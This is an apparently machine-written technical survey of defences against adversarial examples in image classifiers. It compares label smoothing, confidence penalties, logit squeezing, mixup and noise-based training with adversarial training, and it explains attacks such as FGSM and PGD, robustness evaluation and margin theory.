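# Regularisation-based defences against adversarial examples, compared with adversarial training

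## Adversarial examples, attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. In the standard case, an attacker shifts the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network then assigns the picture to an unrelated class, often with high confidence. Researchers have known of the effect in deep networks since 2013 and have proposed many defences. Adversarial training searches for the most harmful version of each training input and trains the network on that. Regularisation-based defences instead soften the labels, penalise overconfident outputs, or add noisy, blended or generated inputs to the training set, in the hope that a smoother or less confident classifier will also be harder to fool. They need much less computation because they skip the search, but their measured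 robustness has usually fallen under stronger attacks.

### Logits, probabilities and loss

A classifier takes an input $x$ (for an image, a long list of pixel values) and returns one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1(x), \dots, z_C(x)$, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

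Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the cross-entropy loss small. For an input with correct class $y$ the loss is

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y(x) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{-(z_y(x) - z_k(x))}\Big)$$

The right-hand form contains only differences between the correct class's logit and the other logits. Each difference is a margin, and the model misclassifies an input when any margin drops below zero.

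Suppose a network gives three classes logits of 4, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. That class has probability 0.94 and the loss is about 0.07. Multiplying every logit by three raises the probability to 0.9999 and reduces the loss to almost zero, but the network still assigns each input to the same class as before. Confidence can therefore change a great deal without moving the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted class changes.

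### The perturbation budget

The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the input, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ caps its size. Most work on images measures size with the $L_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. A common budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, which lets the attacker change each pixel intensity by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. On MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, the usual budget is far larger, 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some experiments instead cap the $L_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of $\delta$, which lets the attacker concentrate most of the change in a few pixels.

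Real attackers do not limit themselves to changes bounded by these norms. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that the setting is highly limited, but they argue that a model which fails in it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. Text needs separate treatment. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out in its guide to attacks on machine learning that language is discrete and that an adversarial text has to preserve the meaning of the original, so a word cannot be changed by 8/255 as a pixel value can.

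### One-step and iterative attacks

Within the budget, the attacker wants the $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible. No formula gives that $\delta$ for a deep network, but there is an easy answer if one pretends that the loss is linear near $x$:

$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \delta_i g_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

Here $g$ is the input gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. Each pixel contributes its own term to the sum, so the best move is to push every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign:

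$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The predicted rise in loss is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient values. For a CIFAR-10 image, this sum has 3,072 terms, so many small changes to the input can add up to a large rise in loss. The method was partly meant to test the hypothesis that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the resulting inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

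FGSM consults the gradient once, at the original input. If the loss surface bends within the budget, that single reading can point somewhere unhelpful. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and reads the gradient afresh at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips any pixel more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit, and in practice also keeps it within the valid intensity range. The attack starts at a random point inside the budget. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes this random start as the only difference between this attack and an older one, the basic iterative method. A restart repeats the attack from another random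 point, and the attacker keeps the most harmful result.

Too few steps, or steps that are too small, leave the attack short of the worst point, and a single unlucky start can trap it at a poor local peak. To examine how serious the problem of local peaks is, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD on individual test images, using 100,000 random starts for each. The runs ended at many different points, but their final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do significantly better than PGD. However, the networks they tested had undergone either ordinary or adversarial training, and PGD's results may vary more on a network trained with a regularisation penalty.

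PGD can also use a loss other than cross-entropy. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used attacks that directly minimise the margin (the correct logit minus the largest other logit), because logits respond more linearly to the input than probabilities do.

### What the attacker knows

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, describe a white-box attacker as one who has access to the model's architecture, weights, defence mechanism, loss function and gradients, but cannot tamper with the training process or the trained weights. Carlini and colleagues justify this level of access with a principle from cryptography: a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands less informed ones, but not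 necessarily vice versa.

In a transferred attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on a substitute model, without access to the target, and then sends them to the target. Kurakin and colleagues report that anywhere from a few per cent to almost all of these examples work. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran plain PGD against public image-and-text models in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, and the resulting examples fooled several companies' chatbots. Researchers also use transferred attacks as a diagnostic, because these attacks do not use the defended model's gradients.

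An adaptive attack is designed for the specific defence it targets. Standard attacks at their default settings are not adaptive, because those settings were tuned on earlier defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues look for possible weak points in a defence, construct a loss function on which gradient descent could succeed, choose a way to minimise it, and repeat the process using what they learn from failed attempts. They circumvented thirteen published defences this way.

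AutoAttack is a common standard test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four components as two self-tuning versions of PGD, one attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, found that AutoAttack reliably beat their own PGD attacks, some of which ran for thousands of iterations. But its settings are fixed, so it cannot replace an attack built around one specific defence.

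### Why a failed attack proves so little

True robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget. An attack tries only some of those perturbations. It can miss an adversarial example that exists, but it cannot find one that does not. Robust accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can only bring the bound down towards the truth. A proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction works from the other side and gives a lower bound:

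$$\text{proved accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

(Papers that report error or risk instead of accuracy state the same rule with the directions reversed.)

The gap on the right can be very large. Uesato and colleagues call it the model's obscurity to the attack and estimated it for several published defences. PixelDefend, which cleans up an image with a generative model before classifying it, fell from 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its original evaluation to below 10% under their attacks. A denoising defence for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, fell from 75% to zero. Their attacks barely changed the accuracy of an adversarially trained network, which was 47%.

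An evaluation that uses many attacks can still overstate robustness if it reports accuracy separately for each attack. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on half of the test images and another fools it on the other half. Accuracy is 50% under each attack, although every image is vulnerable to one of them. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends taking the worst outcome for each image across all attacks before averaging. If enough attacks each fool a different small share of the images, the usual practice of reporting only the strongest attack can understate the error rate by nearly 100 percentage points.

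A bound can sometimes be shown to be loose without running an attack. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at a budget of 0.7, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. An attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

Robustness is hard to prove. Carlini and colleagues note that verifying even modestly sized networks is often computationally intractable, and that a proof covers only specific inputs. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, yields guarantees for large networks, but Zhang and colleagues observe that the guaranteed radius is typically smaller than the perturbations people fail to notice. Nearly all the evidence on confidence penalties and synthetic training inputs therefore comes from attacks, which give only upper bounds on robustness.

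One cause of a loose bound is gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless or misleading to an attack although adversarial examples still exist nearby. The attack's optimiser fails, but the decision boundary stays roughly where it was, so an attack that does not depend on those gradients may still succeed.

### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues started from the quantity they wanted to control, the loss under the worst perturbation in the budget, and minimised that:

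$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big)$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. In practice the procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled training inputs.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each input from a random start.
3. Replace each input with its perturbed version and keep the correct label.
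4. Update the weights once to reduce the loss on the perturbed batch, then return to the first step.

The attack has to run again after each weight update because the perturbation that was worst for the old weights may be harmless for the new ones. Danskin's theorem supports updating the weights with the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation, because under smoothness conditions this is also a valid gradient for the whole min-max problem. Real networks violate those conditions and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

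The search makes the method computationally intensive. Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2/255, so each weight update took eight forward-backward passes instead of the one used in ordinary training. Johnson and Rim estimate that training with $K$ attack steps generally takes roughly $K$ times as much computation as ordinary training.

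Skimping on the search can ruin the result. When Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples at large budgets, the networks overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and showed no robustness to PGD. Training against PGD held up much better, at least on networks with enough capacity (small ones gave up and predicted the same class for everything):

| White-box attack on the adversarially trained network | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
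|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, shorter run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longer run | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

Accuracy on MNIST fell slightly further, to 89.3%, when the 100-step attack had 20 restarts. These figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, but they fall slowly as the attack improves. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on clean images (top row), which was 95.2% for the same CIFAR-10 network after ordinary training.

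In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) independently tested nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Adversarial training did not, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. NIST lists it as one of three classes of defence that have proved resilient, *Contract And Conquer* (2026) credits it with the strongest empirical robustness, and Johnson and Rim describe it as the standard for judging new proposals. However, it does not solve the problem of adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues say that it scales poorly with model size and that protection against one kind of perturbation does not carry over to another.

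Jung and Szyller raise a different worry, that average robustness can hide very weak spots. They planted mislabelled images in the training data of an adversarially trained network. A standard attack at 8/255 succeeded on 37% of ordinary test images, while an attack on the planted images restored the original label in 91% of the cases where the network had learned the false one. Pushing an image back towards its true class is presumably easier than pushing it away, so the result does not invalidate the average.

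### Where regularisation begins

Regularisation, broadly, is any change to training that favours some kinds of solution over others beyond fitting the original labels. Adversarial training would qualify under so wide a definition. The distinction that matters for the comparison is whether training contains an inner search for harmful perturbations. Without one, the objective looks like this:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big( L(\theta, \tilde{x}, \tilde{y}) + \lambda R(\theta, \tilde{x}) \Big)$$

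Here $\tilde{x}$ is a possibly altered input, $\tilde{y}$ a possibly altered label, and $R$ a penalty with weight $\lambda$. Label smoothing alters the label, added noise alters the input, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. $R$ can also penalise the input gradient or the curvature of the loss. The formula has no maximum and no attacker's budget, so any link between a low objective value and high robust accuracy needs separate support, from theory or from testing with attacks.

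Names are a poor guide to which side of the line a method falls on. TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training, has what its literature calls a regularisation term, but computing that term takes an inner search. Adversarial logit pairing is a true hybrid. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, write its objective as

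$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda D\big(z(x), z(x + \delta^*)\big) \Big)$$

where $\delta^*$ is the perturbation that an attack finds and $D$ measures the distance between the two sets of logits. The search comes from adversarial training. The classification loss, however, applies to the clean image, and the adversarial image enters only through the penalty. Pairing the logits of clean or noisy images, with no attack in the loop, is plain regularisation.

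## How confidence penalties and synthetic training data work

Label smoothing, mixup and added noise began as ways to improve accuracy on ordinary test data. Researchers later used them as defences, often at strengths far higher than needed to improve accuracy.

### From distillation to softer labels

The idea of defending a network by softening its labels came from distillation, a way to compress networks. A first network learns from the original labels, and a second, usually smaller network then learns to reproduce the probabilities the first assigns to each training image. Those probabilities contain information that the labels lack. For example, *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) compares two networks that misread a photograph of a BMW in different ways. One gives "Audi" a small probability that is still a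 million times higher than its probability for "carrot", and the other has these two values reversed. If they match in every other respect, the first is the better model.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used distillation to protect a network instead of compressing it. They reasoned that large input gradients make attacks easy, so a defence should make the gradients small. Their "defensive distillation" shrank the gradients by a factor of up to $10^{30}$ and cut the success rate of their attack on an MNIST network from 95.89% to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner (2016) fooled defensively distilled networks with the attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

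Distillation also takes two training runs. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) credits Warde-Farley and Goodfellow (2016) with using label smoothing as a replacement that needs less computation. Label smoothing gives every image of a class the same soft target, so there is no first network to train, but it loses the information about Audis and carrots. According to *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018), the robustness that Warde-Farley and Goodfellow found was small.

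### Label smoothing and its best margin

Label smoothing takes a fraction $\alpha$ of the probability away from the hard label and spreads it evenly over all $C$ classes:

$$\tilde{y}_k = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[k = y] + \frac{\alpha}{C}$$

With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, label smoothing sets the target to 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for every other class. It was originally used to reduce overfitting in an ImageNet classifier. Under a hard label, the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the margins grow, however large they already are, so training always pushes the model towards higher confidence.

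In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) rewrote the smoothed loss in terms of margins, which makes the change easy to see. Let $m_k = z_y - z_k$ be the margin over class $k$. Cross-entropy against the smoothed label is

$$L_{LS} = -\Big(1-\alpha+\frac{\alpha}{C}\Big)\log p_y - \frac{\alpha}{C}\sum_{k\neq y}\log p_k$$

For each wrong class, $\log p_k = \log p_y - m_k$. Substituting this, and using the fact that the targets add up to one, gives

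$$L_{LS} = \log\Big(1+\sum_{k\neq y}e^{-m_k}\Big) + \frac{\alpha}{C}\sum_{k\neq y}m_k$$

The logarithm is the ordinary loss, which falls as the margins grow, but by less and less. The new term rises in direct proportion to the margins, so at some point it must win. To find that point, differentiate with respect to a single margin:

$$\frac{\partial L_{LS}}{\partial m_k} = \frac{\alpha}{C} - \frac{e^{-m_k}}{1+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{-m_j}} = \frac{\alpha}{C} - p_k$$

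The derivative is zero when the network gives class $k$ exactly its target probability. This has to hold for every wrong class, so all the margins are equal, and their common value is the logarithm of the ratio between the two targets:

$$m^* = \ln\frac{1-\alpha+\alpha/C}{\alpha/C} = \ln\Big(\frac{C}{\alpha}-C+1\Big)$$

The loss is convex in the margins, so $m^*$ is its single minimum. It is finite for any $\alpha$ above zero. For ten classes, the formula compares with the logit ranges that Fu and colleagues measured as follows:

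| α | Target, correct class | Target, each other class | Best margin | Measured logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | unlimited | −5.00 to 15 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | ln 91 ≈ 4.5 | −0.55 to 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | ln 11 ≈ 2.4 | −0.30 to 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.09 | ln 2.11 ≈ 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 |

The measured range is slightly wider than the best margin in each case, at about 5 units for $\alpha = 0.1$ and about 0.8 for $\alpha = 0.9$. Its position also makes sense, because the gradients of the loss with respect to the logits add up to zero, so training tends to leave the average logit near zero. The correct logit would then be nine tenths of the margin and each of the others minus one tenth, or 0.67 and −0.07 for $\alpha = 0.9$.

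Summers and Dinneen (2019) provide an independent check in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with a smoothing strength of 0.75 and found that its logits spanned about 1.2 units, compared with 20 for a network without smoothing. Unlike Fu and colleagues, they spread the probability over the wrong classes only, so the target is 0.25 for the correct class and 0.083 for each wrong class, and the best margin is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Strengths from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. In a ten-class problem, a strength of 0.9 under their definition gives every class a target of 0.1, which removes all information about the label, whereas under Fu and colleagues' definition the correct class still has the highest target.

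These settings are extreme compared with those used in ordinary training. Pereyra and colleagues tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.5 and found that 0.1 gave the best accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Fu and colleagues settled on 0.9 for their defence experiments, and Shafahi and colleagues went up to 0.95, where the best margin is only 0.42.

The probability taken from the correct class need not go to all classes equally. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, show that if it goes to the other classes according to any distribution $q'$, the smoothed loss equals ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on a gap between logits:

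$$L_{q'} = L + \alpha\Big(z_y - \sum_k q'_k z_k\Big)$$

Label smoothing moves some of the target probability from the true class to other classes. Spreading it evenly penalises the average margin between the true class's logit and the others. Goibert and Dohmatob's "adversarial label smoothing" gives all of it to the class with the lowest logit, which penalises the largest margin. Their "second-best" variant gives it to the closest rival, which penalises the smallest margin. That is an odd margin for a defence to shrink, since it is usually the one an attacker has to overcome. They reason that overconfidence harms generalisation, and that adversarial examples are a sign of poor generalisation.

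Of all the labels that assign a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ to the correct class, adversarial label smoothing uses the one that makes the loss largest. It leaves the image unchanged and computes this worst-case label from a formula, so it adds no significant training time.

### The entropy penalty

Pereyra and colleagues penalised confidence directly. The entropy of the network's output,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k\log p_k,$$

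is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log C$, when all classes are equal. They subtract a multiple of it from the loss:

$$L_H = -\log p_y - \beta H(p)$$

"Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions" describes an output with all its probability on one class as a frequent symptom of overfitting. It favours regularising outputs over weights because probabilities have a natural scale, while the significance of any one weight depends on the others. A variant applies the confidence penalty only when the output's entropy drops below a threshold, so that it does not slow early training.

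The entropy penalty is closely related to label smoothing. Let $u$ be the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $C$ classes probability $1/C$. Up to a constant and a rescaling, label smoothing adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$ to the ordinary loss. This divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and its value depends on their order. Pereyra and colleagues point out that reversing the order gives their penalty, since $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,u) = \log C - H(p)$. The order matters most for very confident outputs. Label smoothing's divergence grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero, while the reversed divergence never exceeds $\log C$, which is about 2.3 for ten classes.

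Even so, the entropy penalty has a finite best margin too. Setting the derivatives of $L_H$ with respect to the logits to zero gives

$$m^* = \frac{1}{\beta\,p_y}$$

for every wrong class. On CIFAR-10 the most accurate network had $\beta = 0.1$, for which the best margin is about 10, so the penalty hardly affects a network until it is already very sure. With $\beta = 1$, the best value on MNIST, the margin is 2.1 and the correct class has a probability of only about 0.48. The gains in accuracy were small. Error on MNIST was 1.28% with dropout (which switches off random units during training), 1.23% with label smoothing and 1.17% with the entropy penalty.

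### Squeezing and pairing logits

Kannan and colleagues came to confidence penalties by accident. They were developing adversarial logit pairing, which pulls the logits of an image and its adversarial version together, and wanted to know how much of the benefit came from the pairing term alone. As a control, they paired clean images at random. This is clean logit pairing, which for a batch of $n$ images minimises

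$$L + \lambda\,\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n/2}\big\|z(x_i)-z(x_{i+n/2})\big\|^2$$

The control, which trains the classifier to give two random images similar logits, worked well in the researchers' tests. This surprised them because two random images usually belong to different classes, so the training seemed likely to make the classifier worse.

A little algebra suggests why it acts as a confidence penalty. For two independently drawn images, the expected squared distance is twice the variance of the logits:

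$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z(x)-z(x')\|^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|z(x)-\bar{z}\|^2$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the average logit vector over the data. The penalty pulls every image's logits towards this average, and a network whose logits are nearly the same for all images cannot be very sure of any of them. Kannan and colleagues guessed something similar, namely that the network was learning smaller logits, and tested the idea by penalising the size of the logits directly. This is logit squeezing:

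$$L + \lambda\,\|z(x)\|$$

Shafahi and colleagues use the same penalty, taking the norm over the logits of a whole batch. They compared networks before and after adversarial training and found that it had reduced both the gaps between logits and the logits themselves. They chose label smoothing to reproduce the smaller gaps and logit squeezing to reproduce the smaller logits, hoping that the other effects of adversarial training would follow.

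Squeezing and smoothing differ in one respect that Kannan and colleagues point out. Adding 100 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so label smoothing has no effect on the overall level, while logit squeezing pulls it towards zero. They are also not equally safe to turn up. Any smoothing strength below one leaves the correct class with the highest target. For a single image with ten classes and logits centred on zero, however, the norm is about 0.95 times the margin, and once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.95 the best margin is zero. Shafahi and colleagues ran into this kind of collapse on MNIST. With added noise and a squeezing coefficient of 5, their network classified 99.2% of clean test images correctly. With a coefficient of 10, accuracy fell to 12.9%, close to guessing. (Their coefficient multiplies the norm of a batch, so the two thresholds are not on the same scale.)

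Adversarial logit pairing adds the inner search back. Unlike the version that Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye give, Kannan and colleagues' own formula adds the pairing penalty to the full adversarial training loss, which they compute over a mixture of clean and adversarial images. They argue that ordinary adversarial training teaches the network that a perturbed cat is still a cat, but gives it no signal that the perturbed image resembles the particular cat it came from more than any other cat.

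Summers and Dinneen doubted that this was the main effect. They expanded the penalty for a clean image $x$ and its adversarial version $x'$:

$$\|z(x)-z(x')\|^2 = \|z(x)\|^2 - 2\,z(x)\cdot z(x') + \|z(x')\|^2$$

The two squared norms in the expansion are logit squeezing, and only the middle term compares the two images. The expansion alone does not show that logit pairing shrinks logits, because all three terms cancel when the two sets of logits are equal. Summers and Dinneen give a better argument based on scale. Multiplying all logits by a factor $\gamma$ multiplies the penalty by $\gamma^2$, so unless the logits already match, a network can always lower the penalty by shrinking all the logits. Consistent with this, they measured a logit variance on clean CIFAR-10 test images of 8.31 after standard adversarial training and 4.02 with logit pairing.

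### Synthetic inputs and their labels

The other family of methods changes the training images. The new inputs need labels, and those labels determine whether the method also lowers the network's confidence:

| Synthetic input | How to make it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy image | $x+\sigma n$, with $n$ drawn from a standard Gaussian | The original hard label |
| Mixup image | $t\,x+(1-t)\,x'$ | $t\,y+(1-t)\,y'$ |
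| Manifold mixup | The same blend, applied to hidden activations | $t\,y+(1-t)\,y'$ |
| Generated example of a class | A sample from a generative model | The intended class |
| Generated input near the edge of the data | A sample from a generative model | Outside the known classes |
| Synthetic outlier | Smoothed random noise or scrambled pixels | $1/C$ for every class |

Gaussian noise is mostly used with a confidence penalty. Kannan and colleagues relied on it for their best results with clean logit pairing, and Shafahi and colleagues found that without it, smoothing and squeezing gave no robustness to white-box attacks on MNIST. Their explanation is that natural images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible pixel values, and adversarial images lie just outside that region. A penalty computed only on natural images does not constrain the model there, and adding noise moves the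 training points into that outside area.

On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 20 or 30 on the 0–255 scale, although the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8. An image has 3,072 pixel values, so noise with a standard deviation of 20 typically moves it a Euclidean distance of about 1,100 units. An attacker who changes every value by 8 moves it only 443 units, but all in one harmful direction. The noise is spread across all 3,072 dimensions, and its component in any given direction has a standard deviation of just 20. In the attack's direction, that component would have to be 22 standard deviations above its mean to move the image as far as the attack does.

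For simple models, it is possible to say exactly what the noise does. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, analyse a linear predictor trained with squared error, where averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big(y-w\cdot(x+\sigma n)\big)^2 = (y-w\cdot x)^2+\sigma^2\|w\|^2$$

For a linear model with squared-error loss, training with random noise added to the inputs is equivalent, on average, to ridge regression, which penalises the squared size of the weights. This equivalence does not hold exactly for deep networks.

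**Mixup** draws the blending weight $t$ at random for each pair of images, often evenly between 0 and 1. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, and a network that fits this label exactly has a margin of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85, between the two classes. Mixup therefore acts partly as a confidence penalty, applied between training images instead of at them. It also encourages the network to behave linearly between the two images, which Summers and Dinneen suggest may help on unfamiliar inputs.

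Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, were concerned that ordinary networks have decision boundaries that run sharply and close to the data, and that most points in their hidden layers lead to very confident predictions. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose one layer of the network at random.
2. Run two batches of images through the network up to that layer.
3. Blend the two sets of activations, and blend the labels in the same proportion.
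4. Run the blend through the remaining layers, compute the loss and update all the weights, including those below the chosen layer.

Manifold mixup is the same as ordinary mixup if the chosen layer is always the input. In deeper layers, a blend need not correspond to any image. Verma and colleagues found that their method concentrates each class into fewer directions of variation. In a network trained on MNIST, they measured how much the hidden activations of each class vary outside their single strongest direction. The total was 78.67 without mixup, 66.89 with ordinary mixup and 40.98 with manifold mixup. They caution that their evidence shows the decision boundary moving away from the data in some directions, while full robustness would require it to move away in all of them.

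**Synthetic outliers** address high confidence far from the data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this problem is built into most common image classifiers. A ReLU network (one whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged) divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and its logits are linear within each. Anyone who moves outwards from the origin along a ray eventually enters a region and never leaves it. From there on, the logits at the point $s\,x$ are

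$$z_k(s\,x) = s\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k$$

with fixed $v_k$ and $a_k$. The gap between the highest logit and any other grows in proportion to $s$, so for almost every direction the network's confidence approaches 100%. Pixel values have limits, so the theorem does not apply directly to valid images, but it does show that rescaling the softmax afterwards cannot cure the problem.

Their remedy is to train on inputs that plainly belong to no class. Half of their outliers are training images with the pixels shuffled and half are uniform noise. They blur both kinds to make them less grainy, then stretch the contrast back to the full range. Half of each training batch consists of these images, and the objective is

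$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Z\Big(\max_k\log p_k(Z)\Big)$$

where $Z$ is a random outlier. The penalty is lowest when every class has probability $1/C$. Unlike label smoothing, this hardly affects real images. On CIFAR-10 test images, the average probability of the top class was 0.946, compared with 0.949 after ordinary training. On fresh noise images it was 0.100, the lowest value possible with ten classes.

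The low confidence on noise images did not extend far around them. Hein and colleagues used PGD to search near these images for confident predictions, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average top probability rose to 0.985 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 0.102 on MNIST, so how well the constraint spreads depends on the dataset. They then added a search of 40 PGD steps around each noise image to training, which lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 0.112. This version belongs with adversarial training in its method and computational demands, although its search starts from noise images rather than training data.

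Other researchers had used generative models to produce inputs at the edge of the data. Hein and colleagues avoided this because there was evidence that such models can assign a high density to inputs quite unlike the data they are meant to model. Generated images of known classes are also a weak defence if they have hard labels, because they add training points without limiting the classifier's confidence.

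### Cost and coverage

These defences were attractive mainly because they add little computation to training. Kannan and colleagues' adversarial training on ImageNet took about six days on 53 processors. By contrast, the extra computation for clean logit pairing depends only on the number of logits, which is tiny compared with the size of the network or the images. Label smoothing changes a few numbers in the label, and mixup takes a weighted average.

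Shafahi and colleagues quantified the difference for CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues had trained their network for 80,000 iterations with seven-step PGD. Each iteration took eight forward-backward passes, so the training was equivalent to 640,000 iterations with label smoothing or logit squeezing. Many of Shafahi and colleagues' own networks took 160,000 iterations, a quarter as many. The difference is sometimes smaller, because regularised networks often benefit from longer training and some adversarial training uses an attack that needs little computation. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the better of their logit-squeezed networks took 28.8 hours to train and an adversarially trained one took 34.3 hours.

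Hanselle and colleagues' framework shows the consequence of skipping the inner search by separating the choice of training distribution from the choice of which deviations from it to guard against. Label smoothing, mixup and Gaussian noise all change the distribution but guard against no deviations from it, whereas adversarial training guards against a whole neighbourhood of possible inputs. Penalties on entropy or logits change the loss instead of the data, but they too apply only at the points used in training, whether those are real, noisy or blended images.

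Models with a small margin at those points can behave very differently around them. Hanselle and colleagues' linear model gives an extreme case. With two classes labelled −1 and +1 and squared error as the loss, label smoothing multiplies every weight of the best classifier, including the constant term, by $1-\alpha$. All the scores shrink towards zero, but the decision boundary doesn't move, so the smallest perturbation that crosses it stays the same size.

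## What theory says these methods constrain

The smallest perturbation that fools a classifier depends on how large the margin is and how fast it falls as the input changes. Confidence penalties directly shrink the margin, so they can make a network more robust only if they reduce that rate by a larger factor.

### The margin divided by its gradient

Let $m_k(x) = z_y(x) - z_k(x)$ be the margin over class $k$. If the logits are roughly linear near $x$, then

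$$m_k(x+\delta) \approx m_k(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial m_k}{\partial x_i}$$

An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ lowers this sum most by moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its own gradient. The margin then falls by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x m_k\|_1$, where the $L_1$ norm adds up the absolute values of all the entries. It reaches zero at

$$\varepsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k\|_1}$$

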